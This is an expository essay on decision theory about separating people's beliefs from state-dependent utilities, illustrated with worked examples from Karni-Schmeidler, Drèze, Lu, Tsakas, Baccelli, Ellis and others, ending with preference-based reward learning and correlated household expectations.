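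An older theory avoids this by putting all the stipulated probabilities into a single ranking. Karni and Schmeidler's *An Expected Utility Theory for State-Dependent Preferences* (1980) introduced prize-state lotteries, which give known probabilities to pairs such as "$100 and he recovers". In its example, a football fan can watch a game in an open stadium or on television. If the chance of rain is 15 percent, going to the stadium is a lottery with a 15 percent chance of being there in the rain and an 85 percent chance of being there in good weather. The fan can compare this with the matching lottery for television before hearing any forecast. The theory also requires the fan to compare lotteries with different chances of rain, such as the stadium when rain is certain and television when sunshine is certain.

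Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane proved a similar theorem in the article that contains the dollars-and-yen example. They imagined an experiment that determines both the prize and the state. Karni and Schmeidler's proof has four steps.

It begins with ordinary acts, whose outcomes can be lottery tickets. If the person's preferences among these acts satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, we can use those preferences to assign a value w(s, x) to each outcome x in each state s. This value is the probability of the state multiplied by the utility of the outcome in that state.

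Next, the analyst applies the same axioms to the prize-state lotteries and obtains a utility u(s, x). The person's own beliefs don't affect this utility, because each lottery specifies the probability of every prize-state pair. Since a single lottery can include pairs from different states, u measures utility in every state on the same scale, with the same zero and unit.

The third step connects the two scales with a consistency axiom. Take two prize-state lotteries that give every state a positive probability and differ only in what happens in state s. The person must rank them in the same way as the corresponding acts. Within each state, the two scales then rank every lottery alike, so one must be a positive affine transformation of the other:

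w(s, x) = c(s) × u(s, x) + d(s).

Finally, the analyst drops the constants d(s), which don't affect the ranking of acts, and rescales the multipliers c(s) so that they add up to 1. The rescaled multipliers are the person's probabilities, and they are unique as long as the person cares about the prize in every state.

For the wife, ordinary insurance decisions show that the value w of an extra dollar is nine times as high if her husband recovers as if he doesn't. Suppose she is also indifferent between two prize-state lotteries, each with a 0.5 chance of recovery. One pays $10,000 if he recovers, and the other pays $30,000 if he doesn't. On the scale u, an extra dollar is therefore worth three times as much if he recovers. Dividing 9 by 3 gives her odds that he recovers, which are 3 to 1, or a probability of 0.75.

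Prize-state lotteries can also show how much she wants him to recover, which no insurance decision could. Suppose she is indifferent between a 51 percent chance of recovery with no money and a 50 percent chance of recovery with $10,000 whatever happens. If the unit of value is a dollar received if he stays paralysed, the money is worth 0.5 × 30,000 + 0.5 × 10,000 = 20,000 units to her. The extra percentage point in his chance of recovery is worth the same amount, so his recovery is worth 2,000,000 units to her.

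The method can even distinguish the devastated husband from a man who is certain that his wife will live, although both make the same bets. When a lottery stipulates her death, the man who is certain still prefers "$100 and she dies" to "$0 and she dies", while the devastated husband is indifferent. The analyst still can't work out the devastated husband's probability that she will die, because the calculation divides by the utility that money adds in that state, which is zero for him.

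These answers aren't choices, however. Baccelli distinguishes three kinds of comparison. If two prize-state lotteries both match what Mr Smith already believes about the operation, an ordinary bet can reveal his preference between them. If they share some other probability, his preference shows what he would choose if he had different beliefs. But if one makes his wife's survival certain and the other makes her death certain, nobody could ever face the choice. The theorem needs comparisons of this last kind, because only they ensure that the utilities stay the same when the stipulated probability changes.

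It would be easy to ask the wife such questions. But she would have to imagine believing something she doesn't while keeping her actual tastes, and she would face no consequences for answering carelessly. If we trust her answers anyway, it isn't obvious why we shouldn't also trust her to tell us how likely she thinks he is to recover.

### Actions that change the odds

Karni and Schmeidler defended their imaginary comparisons by pointing out that people sometimes make real ones. Someone who cancels a flight in bad weather and travels by land changes their own chances of survival, and so reveals a preference between lotteries that give the same state different probabilities.

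In economics, moral hazard arises when people can influence the events they have bet on or insured against. This influence usually makes their beliefs harder to infer. In an example that Baccelli takes from Drèze, an analyst wants to know how likely an archer thinks he is to hit a target. An archer who will win $100 for a miss may miss on purpose, so the analyst can infer little about his confidence from his willingness to take the bet. Drèze's idea, which goes back to his 1958 dissertation, was to use this influence as evidence. People try harder to bring about a state when they have more to gain in it, so an analyst can use their efforts to infer how much they value a prize in one state compared with another.

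Drèze illustrates the idea in a later paper with a sailor who wants to cross from Bermuda to the Azores. The sailor may meet no storm, a storm that does minor damage, or a storm that breaks the mast. He can go alone or take a volunteer crew, who can't prevent a storm but make the mast less likely to break.

Suppose bet A pays $1,000 more than bet B if the boat suffers minor damage, $500 more if it loses its mast, and the same if there is no storm. The sailor has to choose between two coin tosses:

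| Coin toss | Heads | Tails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One | Sail alone with bet A | Sail with a crew and bet B |
| Two | Sail alone with bet B | Sail with a crew and bet A |

Each toss gives him an even chance of having a crew, so whatever he gains or loses from having one doesn't affect the comparison. If he is indifferent, the advantage of A over B must be worth as much to him alone as with a crew. The crew only shifts some probability from a broken mast to minor damage. The extra $500 with a broken mast must therefore be worth as much to him as the extra $1,000 with minor damage, so a dollar is worth twice as much when the mast breaks.

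The analyst has worked this out without knowing any of the sailor's probabilities, and can now find some of them from ordinary bets. Suppose that when sailing alone, the sailor values a bet that pays $1 if the mast breaks as much as one that pays $2 if the damage is minor. Since a dollar is worth twice as much to him when the mast breaks, he must consider the two outcomes equally likely. An analyst who assumed that a dollar was worth the same to him in both cases would have concluded that he thought a broken mast twice as likely.

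The crew don't help the analyst compare money in calm weather with money in a storm, so Drèze uses tomorrow's weather forecast, which changes the probability of a storm. The weather office supplies the probability of each forecast, so the analyst doesn't have to find out what the sailor expects to hear. In general, the actions and forecasts together have to supply as many independent sets of probabilities as there are states. Drèze concedes that this condition is unlikely to hold in most situations and says the aim was to make the requirements clear.

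Instead of assuming state-independent utility, the method assumes that the sailor's action doesn't change what money is worth to him within a state. This could fail if, for example, he had to fly the crew home after losing the mast, because he would then need money more with a crew than without one. But his choices are real, and someone could in principle offer him the coin tosses.

The method can't reveal the wife's beliefs, because she has no influence over whether her husband recovers. It also doesn't work for an economist who forecasts a recession, or for most of the beliefs we might want to learn from an expert, because they are about things the expert can't control. Drèze accepted the odd conclusion that a subjective probability is precisely definable "only when that probability is chosen by the decision-maker".

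### Choices with better information

Information can change someone's probabilities even when they cannot influence the state. In *Bayesian Identification*, Lu (2019) uses this to identify both beliefs and state-dependent utilities from how often people make each choice. Lu suggests applying the method to detect bias in hiring, loan approvals and medical advice.

Suppose a loan officer receives a report on each applicant. It is favourable for 80 percent of the people who would repay and 30 percent of those who would default. The officer approves exactly the applicants with favourable reports, who make up 60 percent of the total. If p is the probability that an applicant would repay, then

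0.8p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.6,

so p is 0.6. If reports are favourable as often as the officer expects, this is also the officer's own probability of repayment before reading a report. The analyst didn't have to assume anything about how bad a default is for the officer.

This calculation requires the analyst to know how accurate the reports are. Lu shows that an analyst who doesn't know this can instead compare choices under two kinds of information, one strictly more informative than the other. To see why this works, take a simplified example. After a brief report, the officer puts the probability of repayment at 0.4 for half the applicants and 0.6 for the rest. After a full credit history, the officer puts it at 0.2 for half and 0.8 for the rest. The average, here 0.5, must be the same in both cases, because people who update their beliefs correctly can't expect new information to raise or lower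 their probability on average.

Now suppose an analyst triples the officer's odds of repayment and, to compensate, triples the utilities at stake in a default. This rescaled account predicts the same decision for every applicant. But it changes the average probabilities:

| Information | Officer's probabilities | Average | Rescaled probabilities | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brief report | 0.4 or 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.67 or 0.82 | 0.74 |
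| Full credit history | 0.2 or 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.43 or 0.92 | 0.68 |

The officer can't have started with a probability of both 0.74 and 0.68, so the analyst can reject the rescaled account.

This method uses only real choices, and banks already have the records. It assumes that the officer updates correctly and that having more information doesn't change how much the officer cares about each outcome. *Information-dependent Utilities and Beliefs* (Dillenberger, Krishna and Sadowski, 2020) develops a model in which the second assumption fails. People who choose what to find out may also think harder about how to evaluate their options, so both their beliefs and their utilities depend on the information they choose. For example, reading full credit histories could change how much the loan officer cares about a default. This risk is probably smaller if the bank decides which reports the officer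 sees.

A more serious limitation, which Tsakas points out, is that the method needs many independent decisions. A loan officer makes thousands, but the wife has only one husband, who will either recover this year or not.

### Betting on something else

Tsakas's own method works for events that happen only once. The analyst finds a second uncertain fact, called a proxy, that is related to the husband's recovery but doesn't matter to the wife once she knows whether he has recovered. Suppose he is in a clinical trial and has a 50 percent chance of receiving a promising drug instead of a placebo. His wife knows this but not which one he received.

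We first offer her bets that pay only if he recovers. She can choose $100 if he recovers and had the drug, or $100 if he recovers and a roulette wheel lands on a winning number, which has probability q. She may value money more if he recovers, but both bets pay only in that case, so this doesn't affect her choice between them. If she is indifferent when q is 0.6, then 0.6 is her probability that he had the drug, given that he recovers. Suppose similar bets that pay only if he stays paralysed give a probability of 0.3.

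These two numbers, averaged according to how likely she thinks recovery is, must give the known 50 percent chance of the drug. If her overall probability of recovery is λ, then

0.6λ + 0.3(1 − λ) = 0.5,

so λ is 2/3. We can now fill in her probability for every combination:

| | He recovers | He stays paralysed | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drug | 0.400 | 0.100 | 0.500 |
| Placebo | 0.267 | 0.233 | 0.500 |

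The 2/3 figure includes the chance that the drug helps him. To find what she would have believed without the trial, we look only at the placebo row, where her probability that he recovers is 0.267 / 0.5, or about 0.53. Her indifference about the original insurance policy then implies that a dollar is worth about 7.9 times as much to her if he recovers. In Tsakas's version, she reports 0.8 and 0.4 instead of 0.6 and 0.3. Her overall probability is then 0.25, her probability given the placebo is 0.10, and a dollar is worth 81 times as much to her if he recovers.

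The method replaces state-independent utility with three assumptions that choices can't confirm. Once the wife knows whether her husband has recovered, she must not care whether he had the drug, so the drug can't have side effects that worry her. She must believe the stated 50 percent, and the placebo must not change her opinion of his chances of recovery. To rule out a placebo effect, Tsakas supposes that the husband doesn't know he is in the trial, which would be hard to reconcile with informed consent.

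Her two conditional probabilities must also differ. If both were 0.5, any value of λ would fit. With more than two states, the proxy needs at least as many possible values as there are states, and no state's conditional probabilities can be a weighted sum of the others'.

Her answers can show that at least one assumption is false. If she said 0.6 and 0.55, for example, no value of λ would give 0.5. But answers that fit the assumptions don't prove them true. An analyst could still rescale her utilities if money might be worth more to her when the drug cured him than when he recovered without it.

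Tsakas compares the method to instrumental variables, which economists use when they can't assume that the variable they are studying is unrelated to the errors in their model. They find another variable for which that assumption is easier to defend. Instruments that are only weakly related to the variable of interest give unreliable results, and the comparison suggests that a weak proxy would too. If the wife says 0.52 and 0.48, the method calculates her probability of recovery given the placebo as 0.48. Changing her second answer to 0.49 lowers the result to 0.32. People rarely know their own probabilities to within one percentage point, so the proxy has to make a substantial difference to what she believes.

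The analyst can choose the proxy, though, and doesn't need a clinical trial. The proxy could be a gene that half of all men carry and that affects only recovery. The wife's ordinary belief is then the overall probability she gives to her husband's recovery, because she has never known whether he has the gene.

If no suitable proxy exists, Tsakas shows how to make one from an urn. The analyst asks a group of doctors to predict whether the husband will recover, and puts in a green ball for each yes and a red ball for each no. The analyst then adds meaningless balls, half of them green and half red, and draws a ball from the urn. If it is green, the analyst tells the wife so, along with what share of the green balls are real predictions. She then bets on whether this ball was a real prediction, first on the condition that her husband recovers and then on the condition that he doesn't. The doctors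 don't have to be good at predicting, and the analyst doesn't have to know how good the wife thinks they are. The wife only has to think that their predictions carry some information.

The same procedure could help researchers who study political bias. Supporters of a candidate tend to give that candidate a better chance of winning than opponents do. This difference may be wishful thinking, but if researchers pay people for accurate forecasts, it may also reflect how much those people would value the money under each winner. A proxy could separate the two explanations.

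Of all these methods, the proxy method looks the most practical for a single event, because with two states it needs only two probabilities, and real bets can supply both. But the bets are unusual, because the wife has to reason backwards from her husband's recovery to the treatment he received, and the calculation assumes she does this correctly. Tsakas suggested in *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (2022) that an analyst could measure how people's updating departs from the rules of probability and correct for it. That would take additional data.

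Earlier methods by Karni and by Jean-Yves Jaffray also used bets, but they either needed enormous stakes or dealt only with hidden payments. The methods with enormous stakes assume that utility in each state has an upper and lower limit, and their estimates get closer to the person's true probabilities as the prizes grow. The analyst would have to pay out vast sums or ask people to imagine them.

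### Is influence necessary?

In a 2019 review of the problem, Baccelli uses a single argument to reject two views that experts widely held at the time. The first is that a person's choices reveal their probabilities only for states they can influence. The second is that the problem affects all theories of choice equally, including those that depart from expected utility. The argument also covers the case in which Mr Smith had a range of probabilities from 1/4 to 3/4.

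Suppose the probabilities a person uses depend on the act they are considering. If p(s, f) is the probability they use for state s when considering act f, they value the act at

U(f) = p(s₁, f) × u(f(s₁)) + p(s₂, f) × u(f(s₂)) + …

To rescale the utilities, an analyst would multiply them by some positive number m(s) in each state and divide the probabilities by the same number. If m(s) has to be the same for every act, the new probabilities must add up to 1 for every act:

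p(s₁, f) / m(s₁) + p(s₂, f) / m(s₂) + … = 1.

Each set of probabilities the person uses gives one such equation. Setting every m(s) to 1 solves all the equations, because the original probabilities add up to 1. If there are as many linearly independent sets of probabilities as there are states, this is the only solution, so the analyst can't rescale anything.

Even with enough sets of probabilities, the equations can have more than one solution if the sets are too alike. In one of Baccelli's examples, a person uses the probabilities (1/6, 1/3, 1/2), (1/8, 1/2, 3/8) and (1/12, 2/3, 1/4) for three states. The third state is always three times as likely as the first, so multipliers of 1/2, 1 and 3/2 solve the equations, as do multipliers of 1. Replacing the second and third sets with (5/8, 1/8, 1/4) and (3/10, 1/10, 3/5) leaves multipliers of 1 as the only solution.

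The equations don't depend on why the probabilities vary. The archer's probability of a miss depends on the bet because he can aim to suit it. Mr Smith can't affect his wife's operation, but the probability he uses also varies with the bet, because he always picks the least favourable one in his range. The probabilities can therefore vary even when the decision maker has no influence over the state, and some theories that depart from expected utility are less affected by the problem.

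The argument also applies to Drèze's original model, in which a person secretly does whatever makes their bet most likely to pay off. An optimist who has no influence over the outcome, but judges each bet by the most favourable probability, would make the same choices. An analyst can recover the range of probabilities from these choices but can't tell whether it reflects what the person can bring about or what they hope for.

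Baccelli's result needs several assumptions. There must be a best and a worst act. A finite number of sets of probabilities must be enough to describe the person's beliefs, and each set must give every state a positive probability. If the person does influence the state, every way of doing so must be equally burdensome to them. Most importantly, utility may vary from state to state only in a way that doesn't depend on the act. Otherwise, the analyst could use different multipliers for each act, and the original problem would return for each act.

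Baccelli considers this restriction weaker than state-independent utility but open to a similar objection, since choices can't confirm it either. The result also doesn't help with someone who has no influence and maximises expected utility, because all the equations are then identical.

### Nau's alternative

The decision theorist Robert Nau drew a different lesson from the problem in 2001. Nau thought the problem affected theories outside expected utility just as badly, and that a true probability "makes sense only when it is regarded as a primitive". On this view, we have to take beliefs as basic and learn about them from what people say, rather than define them by choices. Nau also argued that economists can do much of their work with the products of probability and utility alone.

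Baccelli's theorem shows that Nau's claim about other theories was too broad, at least if we accept the restriction on utility. Nau is right that bets on the states themselves will never be enough for people who maximise expected utility, but it doesn't follow that verbal reports are the only evidence. Tsakas also treats beliefs as real, not merely as parameters in a model of choice, yet uses bets to measure them. The proxy method assumes that the wife doesn't care which pill her husband took once he has recovered. Her bets can't prove this, but it is much easier to believe than that a dollar is worth the same to her whether or not he recovers.

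## What happens when uncertainties depend on one another?

The clinical trial could reveal the wife's beliefs only because she thought the drug and her husband's recovery were related. Most decisions involve connections like this, and the analyst often doesn't know which ones the person believes in. Uncertain events can depend on one another, as when a snowstorm delays both the bus and the train. They can also depend on what the person does, as when a commuter who leaves home early is less likely to be late. The value of a choice can depend on later choices, as when a season ticket is worth buying only if the commuter will keep using it. In each case, an analyst can mistake a belief about a connection for a preference.

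### Two projects

Suppose an investor can buy two projects, each paying 100 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. The investor thinks each project has an even chance of success and has a utility of √x for x units of money. One project alone has an expected utility of 0.5 × √100 = 5. Its certainty equivalent, the sure amount the investor considers equally good, is 25, because √25 is also 5.

Bets on each project separately don't show how the investor thinks the two projects' outcomes are related. If one project succeeds exactly when the other fails, the pair pays 100 for certain. If they succeed or fail together, the pair has an expected utility of 0.5 × √200, or about 7.07, and is worth only 50 to the investor. If they are independent, both succeed with probability 0.25 and exactly one succeeds with probability 0.5. The expected utility is then 0.25 × √200 + 0.5 × √100, or about 8.54, and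 the pair is worth about 72.9.

An analyst who already knew the investor's utility function and the chance of each project could work backwards from the value of the pair to the chance that both succeed. But suppose the analyst knows only the two certainty equivalents, 25 and 72.9. The analyst assumes that utility is x^a for some a below 1, where a lower a means a stronger dislike of risk, and that the investor thinks the projects are equally likely to succeed. If p is the chance that a given project succeeds and r is the chance that both do, then

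p × 100^a = 25^a

r × 200^a + 2(p − r) × 100^a = 72.9^a.

These are two equations with three unknowns, so many solutions fit. Here are three of them:

| a | Chance that each project succeeds | Chance that both succeed | Chance that one succeeds if the other does |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.45 | 0.536 | 0.323 | 0.60 |
| 0.50 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.50 |
| 0.55 | 0.467 | 0.173 | 0.37 |

In the middle row, the projects are independent. In the top row, the investor dislikes risk more, gives each project a higher chance of success, and thinks the projects tend to succeed together. If projects with those chances were independent, both would succeed with probability 0.287. In the bottom row, the investor dislikes risk less, gives each project a lower chance of success, and thinks one tends to succeed when the other fails.

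Offering larger or smaller projects doesn't help. If each project paid 1,000, the certainty equivalents would be 250 and 729 in all three rows, because multiplying every sum by 10 multiplies every utility by 10^a.

A lottery with known odds does help. A roulette bet with an even chance of paying 100 is worth 21.4 to the investor in the top row, 25 to the one in the middle and 28.4 to the one at the bottom. Once the analyst has used these values to find a, he or she can solve the two equations for p and r. This method assumes that money is worth the same whether or not the projects succeed, so the problem of state-dependent utility remains.

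A bet that paid 100 only if both projects succeeded would also separate the three rows, because its certainty equivalents would be about 8.1, 6.3 and 4.1. But this works only because the analyst has assumed that utility is a power of money. Without that assumption, each new certainty equivalent is another sum of unknown utility. Comparing the bet directly with the roulette wheel, as we did for the late bus, is safer because it gives r whatever the shape of the utility function.

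The analyst would need many such bets for a larger portfolio. Ten projects have ten individual probabilities, but fully describing how the projects might turn out together takes 1,023 probabilities.

### Bets that always pay the same

An investor's beliefs about how projects are related can also be wrong. *Correlation Misperception in Choice* (Ellis and Piccione, 2016) shows how an analyst can detect this from choices. Suppose one bet pays $100 if tomorrow's highest temperature is below 30 degrees Celsius, and another pays $100 if it is at least 86 degrees Fahrenheit. These are the same temperature, so exactly one of the bets will pay. Someone who knows this values the pair at $100, while someone who can't convert between the scales may strictly prefer a sure $100 to the pair.

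If that person has a utility of √x, gives each bet an even chance of paying and values the pair at $72.90, the calculation is the same as for the two independent projects. The person acts as if there were a one in four chance that both bets pay and a one in four chance that neither does, although exactly one bet must pay.

Even without these numbers, the analyst can tell that something is wrong if the decision maker strictly prefers one of two portfolios that always pay the same. Ellis and Piccione give the example of an investor who prefers a fund that tracks the S&P 500 to the 500 stocks themselves, held in the right proportions and with no transaction costs.

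Such an investor might just dislike holding 500 things. To rule this out, the theory includes an axiom called Weak Monotonicity, which requires a person to consider one portfolio at least as good as another if it would be at least as good however their payoffs were related. Preferring a sure $100 to the two temperature bets satisfies the axiom, because someone who can't convert the scales might fear that neither bet will pay. Preferring a sure $100 to two separate payments of $51 violates it, so an analyst couldn't attribute that choice to a misunderstanding of how the payoffs are related.

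Under this axiom and the usual ones for expected utility, the person acts as if they sort assets into groups and understand the connections within each group. Celsius bets might form one group and Fahrenheit bets another. The person then has beliefs about how the groups are related, as if Celsius and Fahrenheit measured two different temperatures. If each group contains enough different bets, choices identify the broadest groups the person understands.

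The utility function determines whether choices also identify the beliefs that connect the groups. A risk-neutral investor values the two projects together at 200 × p, whatever the chance that both succeed, so that chance can't be inferred from the value of the pair. An investor with quadratic utility cares how assets move in pairs, but the probability this investor assigns to three assets failing at once can't be inferred from choices among portfolios. Ellis and Piccione prove that the joint beliefs are unique if the utility function is continuous and not a polynomial. Many of the functions that economists normally use meet these conditions.

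Sometimes no single set of joint beliefs fits. In *Correlation Concern*, Ellis (2021) adds a second choice to the temperature example. One option is a single bet that wins $100 below 30 degrees Celsius and loses $100 otherwise. The other is to hold the Celsius bet and sell the Fahrenheit bet, which always pays the same amount as the single bet. A person who is unsure of the conversion might reasonably take the simpler option in both choices.

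A risk-averse person with one joint probability wouldn't avoid the combined bets in both choices. If they avoid the pair in the first choice, they do so because they think both bets might pay, or neither. But in the second choice, their gains and losses would cancel in those same cases, so the combination would look safer than the single bet.

Ellis explains both choices by supposing the person has several joint probabilities in mind and judges each portfolio by whichever is worst for it. Some evidence suggests that people do this. Ellis cites a 2018 experiment by Larry Epstein and Yoram Halevy, who offered people bets that depended on two events without telling them how the events were related. Most subjects made choices that no single joint probability could explain, and most of those subjects either preferred bets that didn't depend on how the events were related or were indifferent.

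### What causes what

Drèze used people's influence over events to measure what money is worth to them in different states. But people can be wrong about what their actions do. In *Subjective Causality in Choice*, Ellis and Thysen (2021) ask how an analyst could infer people's beliefs about cause and effect from their choices.

The main example is a doctor who treats patients at risk of Alzheimer's disease. The doctor's records show each patient's treatment, whether they developed amyloid plaques or neurofibrillary tangles (two changes in the brain), and whether they got the disease. One doctor might believe that treatments affect plaque and that plaque alone causes Alzheimer's. Another might believe that treatments affect tangles and that tangles cause both plaque and Alzheimer's. Evidence that a new drug reduces plaque would persuade only the first doctor to prescribe it. An analyst who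 assumed that both doctors thought plaque caused Alzheimer's might conclude that the second cared less about preventing it.

Ellis and Thysen assume that doctors estimate each link in the chain from their own records and then combine the links. The doctor who blames plaque calculates

P(plaque | treatment) × P(healthy | plaque) + P(no plaque | treatment) × P(healthy | no plaque),

and then chooses between treatments by the softmax rule. The doctor never checks directly whether patients who had one treatment were healthier than patients who had another.

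This leads to odd behaviour, because the doctor's choices also determine what is in the records. In one deliberately artificial example, three treatments each leave half the patients healthy:

| Treatment | Plaque, healthy | Plaque, ill | No plaque, healthy | No plaque, ill |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| C | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

If only A and B are available, every patient without plaque is ill. Plaque therefore looks protective, and the doctor favours A, which always produces it. With the utilities in the example, the doctor chooses A about 84 percent of the time and B about 16 percent. When C becomes available, the records can settle into a pattern in which plaque no longer predicts health, and the doctor chooses each treatment a third of the time. Adding C then roughly doubles how often the doctor chooses B. This can't happen under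 softmax alone, or under any other model in which people maximise a randomly varying utility.

A doctor's mistake can also produce records that seem to confirm it. Suppose a drug always prevents the disease but causes plaque, while half of untreated patients develop plaque and all of those fall ill. If the doctor rarely prescribes the drug, nearly everyone with plaque in the records is ill, so a drug that causes plaque looks harmful. If the doctor usually prescribes it, nearly everyone with plaque is healthy, and the drug looks beneficial. In Ellis and Thysen's example, a doctor with the same utilities and causal beliefs could settle into withholding the drug from more than 99 percent of patients or from only a few percent.

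The analyst can find out which causes a doctor believes in by looking for choices where one of the suspected links is absent. Suppose plaque is equally common under two treatments and unrelated to tangles or health. A doctor who blames only plaque will be equally likely to choose either treatment, even if one leaves many more patients healthy. A doctor who thinks the treatments also work through tangles may favour one of them.

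A doctor may think that treatments affect plaque, plaque causes tangles, and tangles cause the disease. Breaking each link in turn shows that the doctor considers both plaque and tangles essential, but not which the doctor thinks comes first. To learn the order, the analyst needs two treatments under which tangles are unrelated to health. If the doctor is always indifferent between such treatments, the doctor must see tangles as the last step before the disease.

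Ellis and Thysen prove that choices identify the shortest chains of causes that lead from the action to the outcome, and the utility function up to an added constant. The unit of utility isn't arbitrary here, because the model fixes how random the choices are. Choices don't identify beliefs about anything off those chains, such as the later effects of the disease. They also don't identify the direction of a link between plaque and tangles if the doctor thinks that treatments affect both directly and that both cause the disease.

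To use the method, the analyst has to know what each treatment really does and observe the doctor's settled behaviour with many specially chosen sets of treatments. It would be easier to use in a laboratory, where an experimenter could give people the records. But the question it addresses matters in practice. A firm that offers minority workers lower wages may dislike employing them, or it may believe that some attribute correlated with minority status, such as education, affects productivity. Scholarships for minority students might change the firm's offers in the second case but not in the first.

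### Choices that lead to other choices

People also choose things for what they make possible later. Suppose a worker is indifferent between spending the evenings on a training course and staying at home. A promotion next year would be worth 100 units of utility, and the worker multiplies next year's utility by a discount factor. The unpleasantness of the course must exactly cancel the benefit of better prospects:

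unpleasantness = discount factor × increase in the chance of promotion × 100.

The worker's indifference fits many combinations:

| Discount factor | Increase in the chance of promotion, as the worker sees it | Unpleasantness of the course |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 72 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 45 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 25 |
| 0 | Any | 0 |

If the analyst misjudges what the worker expects from the course, the error carries over into the estimate of the worker's utilities. For example, an analyst who assumes the worker ignores the future will conclude that the worker finds the course no worse than an evening at home.

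Economists use models of this kind, called dynamic discrete choice models, to study education, retirement and decisions about having children. John Rust showed in 1994 that choices generally don't identify them. In *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*, Magnac and Thesmar (2002) worked out exactly how much is missing. In their model, the value of option i in situation x is

v(i, x) = u(i, x) + β × (expected value of the best option next period, given i and x),

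where u is the utility the person gets now and β is the discount factor. Small random influences on utility also affect each choice.

The analyst has to supply the discount factor, the distribution of the random influences, and the present and future values of one reference option in every situation. Exactly one set of utilities for the other options then fits the data, but different assumptions would give a different set that fits equally well. Any forward-looking person's choices can therefore also be explained as those of someone who ignores the future, a result Magnac and Thesmar credit to the economist Charles Manski.

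The analyst can't get the future values from next year's choices. Those choices show which tasks a promoted worker prefers and, separately, which tasks a worker without a promotion prefers. They don't show how much better it is to be promoted, just as the wife's insurance decisions didn't show how much she wanted her husband to recover.

If the analyst knows the discount factor and the distribution of the random influences, the worker's choices identify a comparison between two plans. In one, the worker takes the course this year and the reference option next year; in the other, the reference option both years. After that, the worker chooses whatever is best under both plans.

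Economists often fill the gap by setting the utility of the reference option to zero in every situation. *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2018) notes that data can't refute this convention without further restrictions. It also shows how a restriction on present utility can help identify the discount factor. Suppose the course is equally unpleasant for two workers but would improve one worker's prospects more. If that worker is keener to enrol, the difference must come from how much the worker values the future.

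The convention about the reference option can also distort predictions. *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021) reports Victor Aguirregabiria and Junichi Suzuki's finding that the convention can even reverse the sign of a policy's predicted effect if the policy changes how likely one situation is to follow another.

All this assumes that the analyst knows what people expect. Magnac and Thesmar assume perfect expectations, which they call "quite a strong assumption though not surprising". *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) also assumes that people's expectations were rational, and so infers them from what actually happened. If the course raises the chance of promotion by 0.5 but the worker believes it raises the chance by 0.8, this method gives an unpleasantness of 45 instead of 72.

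An analyst who knows enough about the task can sometimes recover both the false expectations and the utilities. *Inverse Rational Control* (Wu, Schrater and Pitkow, 2018) simulates an animal that moves between two boxes where food appears and disappears. Coloured lights give unreliable clues about whether a box contains food. The animal overestimates how quickly food comes and goes, and it dislikes travelling and pressing the button that opens a box. The researchers recovered its false beliefs and the strength of these dislikes from its actions and the colours it saw. But they already knew how the task worked and that the animal chose almost rationally. They had only a few numbers to estimate, and they measured each dislike against the value of one piece of food. An analyst rarely knows this much about a worker's career.

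### Separating goals from expectations

Another approach is to watch what people do and also ask them to judge outcomes. Developers of AI systems often show people two short clips of a system's behaviour and ask which they prefer. In *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, Marklund and Van Roy (2024) consider how to interpret these answers when people have false beliefs about what would happen next.

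In one example, a person wants a robot to reach some treasure quickly. In clip A the robot takes one step to the left, and in clip B it takes two steps by another route. Someone who believes the robot can leave the grid on the left and reappear on the right, near the treasure, prefers A, while someone who believes the left side is a dead end prefers B.

The usual method assumes that people prefer the clip with the higher total reward. If each step carries a small penalty, everyone should then prefer A, whatever they believe about the grid. A more recent method assumes that people judge how close each move is to the best possible one, and that they know how the grid works. If the left side is a dead end and the person chooses A by mistake, this method will infer that the person likes the left side of the grid for its own sake.

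Marklund and Van Roy instead score a clip by its bootstrapped return:

sum of the rewards in the clip + V(final position),

where V is how much reward the person expects after the clip ends. The person who believes in the shortcut then has a high V at the left edge but gets no reward for being there.

The analyst can separate V from the rewards along the way because V applies only to a clip's final position. If two clips end in the same position, V cancels out, and the person's choice between them depends only on those rewards. If someone likes clips that end at the left edge but doesn't care whether a clip passes through it on the way to somewhere else, the edge must matter to them only for what they expect to follow. Similarly, a chess player may like clips in which the opponent loses a queen only because this makes winning more likely.

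The central theorem assumes that some reward function represents the person's preferences over endless futures, and that the person ranks clips exactly as they would rank the futures they imagine after each clip. The person must also have one fixed picture of how the world works and what the robot will do, in which the starting point makes no difference in the long run. Under these conditions, every combination of rewards and V that fits all the person's comparisons contains a correct reward function, even if that picture is false.

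Marklund and Van Roy tested the method on two simulated people who wanted a robot to reach the corner of a five-by-five grid. One of them wrongly believed that the robot could pass through walls and come out on the other side. The method recovered the same rewards from both, although it needed about 15,000 comparisons of short clips to reduce the typical error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. It learned more slowly when expectations about the future influenced the choices more, and faster when the clips ended in the same place.

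This is consistent with the result about dynamic discrete choice because the data are different. To measure how unpleasant the course is, we would ask the worker to compare a year of evenings on the course with a year of evenings at home, with both leading to the same job and the same prospects. The worker's actual decision about enrolling always involves both the course and its consequences.

The simulated people followed the model exactly, but real people may not. Marklund and Van Roy acknowledge that the new method also gives misleading rewards if people do judge each move by how close it is to the best one and have false beliefs about which move is best.

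### Beliefs that offset one another

Real financial decisions depend on many expectations at once. In *Correlated Beliefs and Lifecycle Behavior*, Choukhmane and Earnest (2026) point out that a household may save too little if it is too optimistic about its future income, and too much if it overestimates how long it will live. A household that makes both mistakes might save the right amount. An analyst who saw only its savings could conclude that its beliefs were accurate, or mistake an unusual combination of beliefs for unusual patience.

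To find out which combinations are common, researchers surveyed about 1,000 American adults in July 2025 and about 1,000 in January 2026, with 600 people taking part both times. Participants gave their expectations about ten things, including stock returns, house prices, inflation, wages, job loss and how long they would live. Three underlying factors accounted for 53 percent of the variation in their answers. One covered stocks and housing, another interest rates and inflation, and the third jobs, wages and life expectancy. People who expected high stock returns, for example, also tended to expect house prices to rise quickly.

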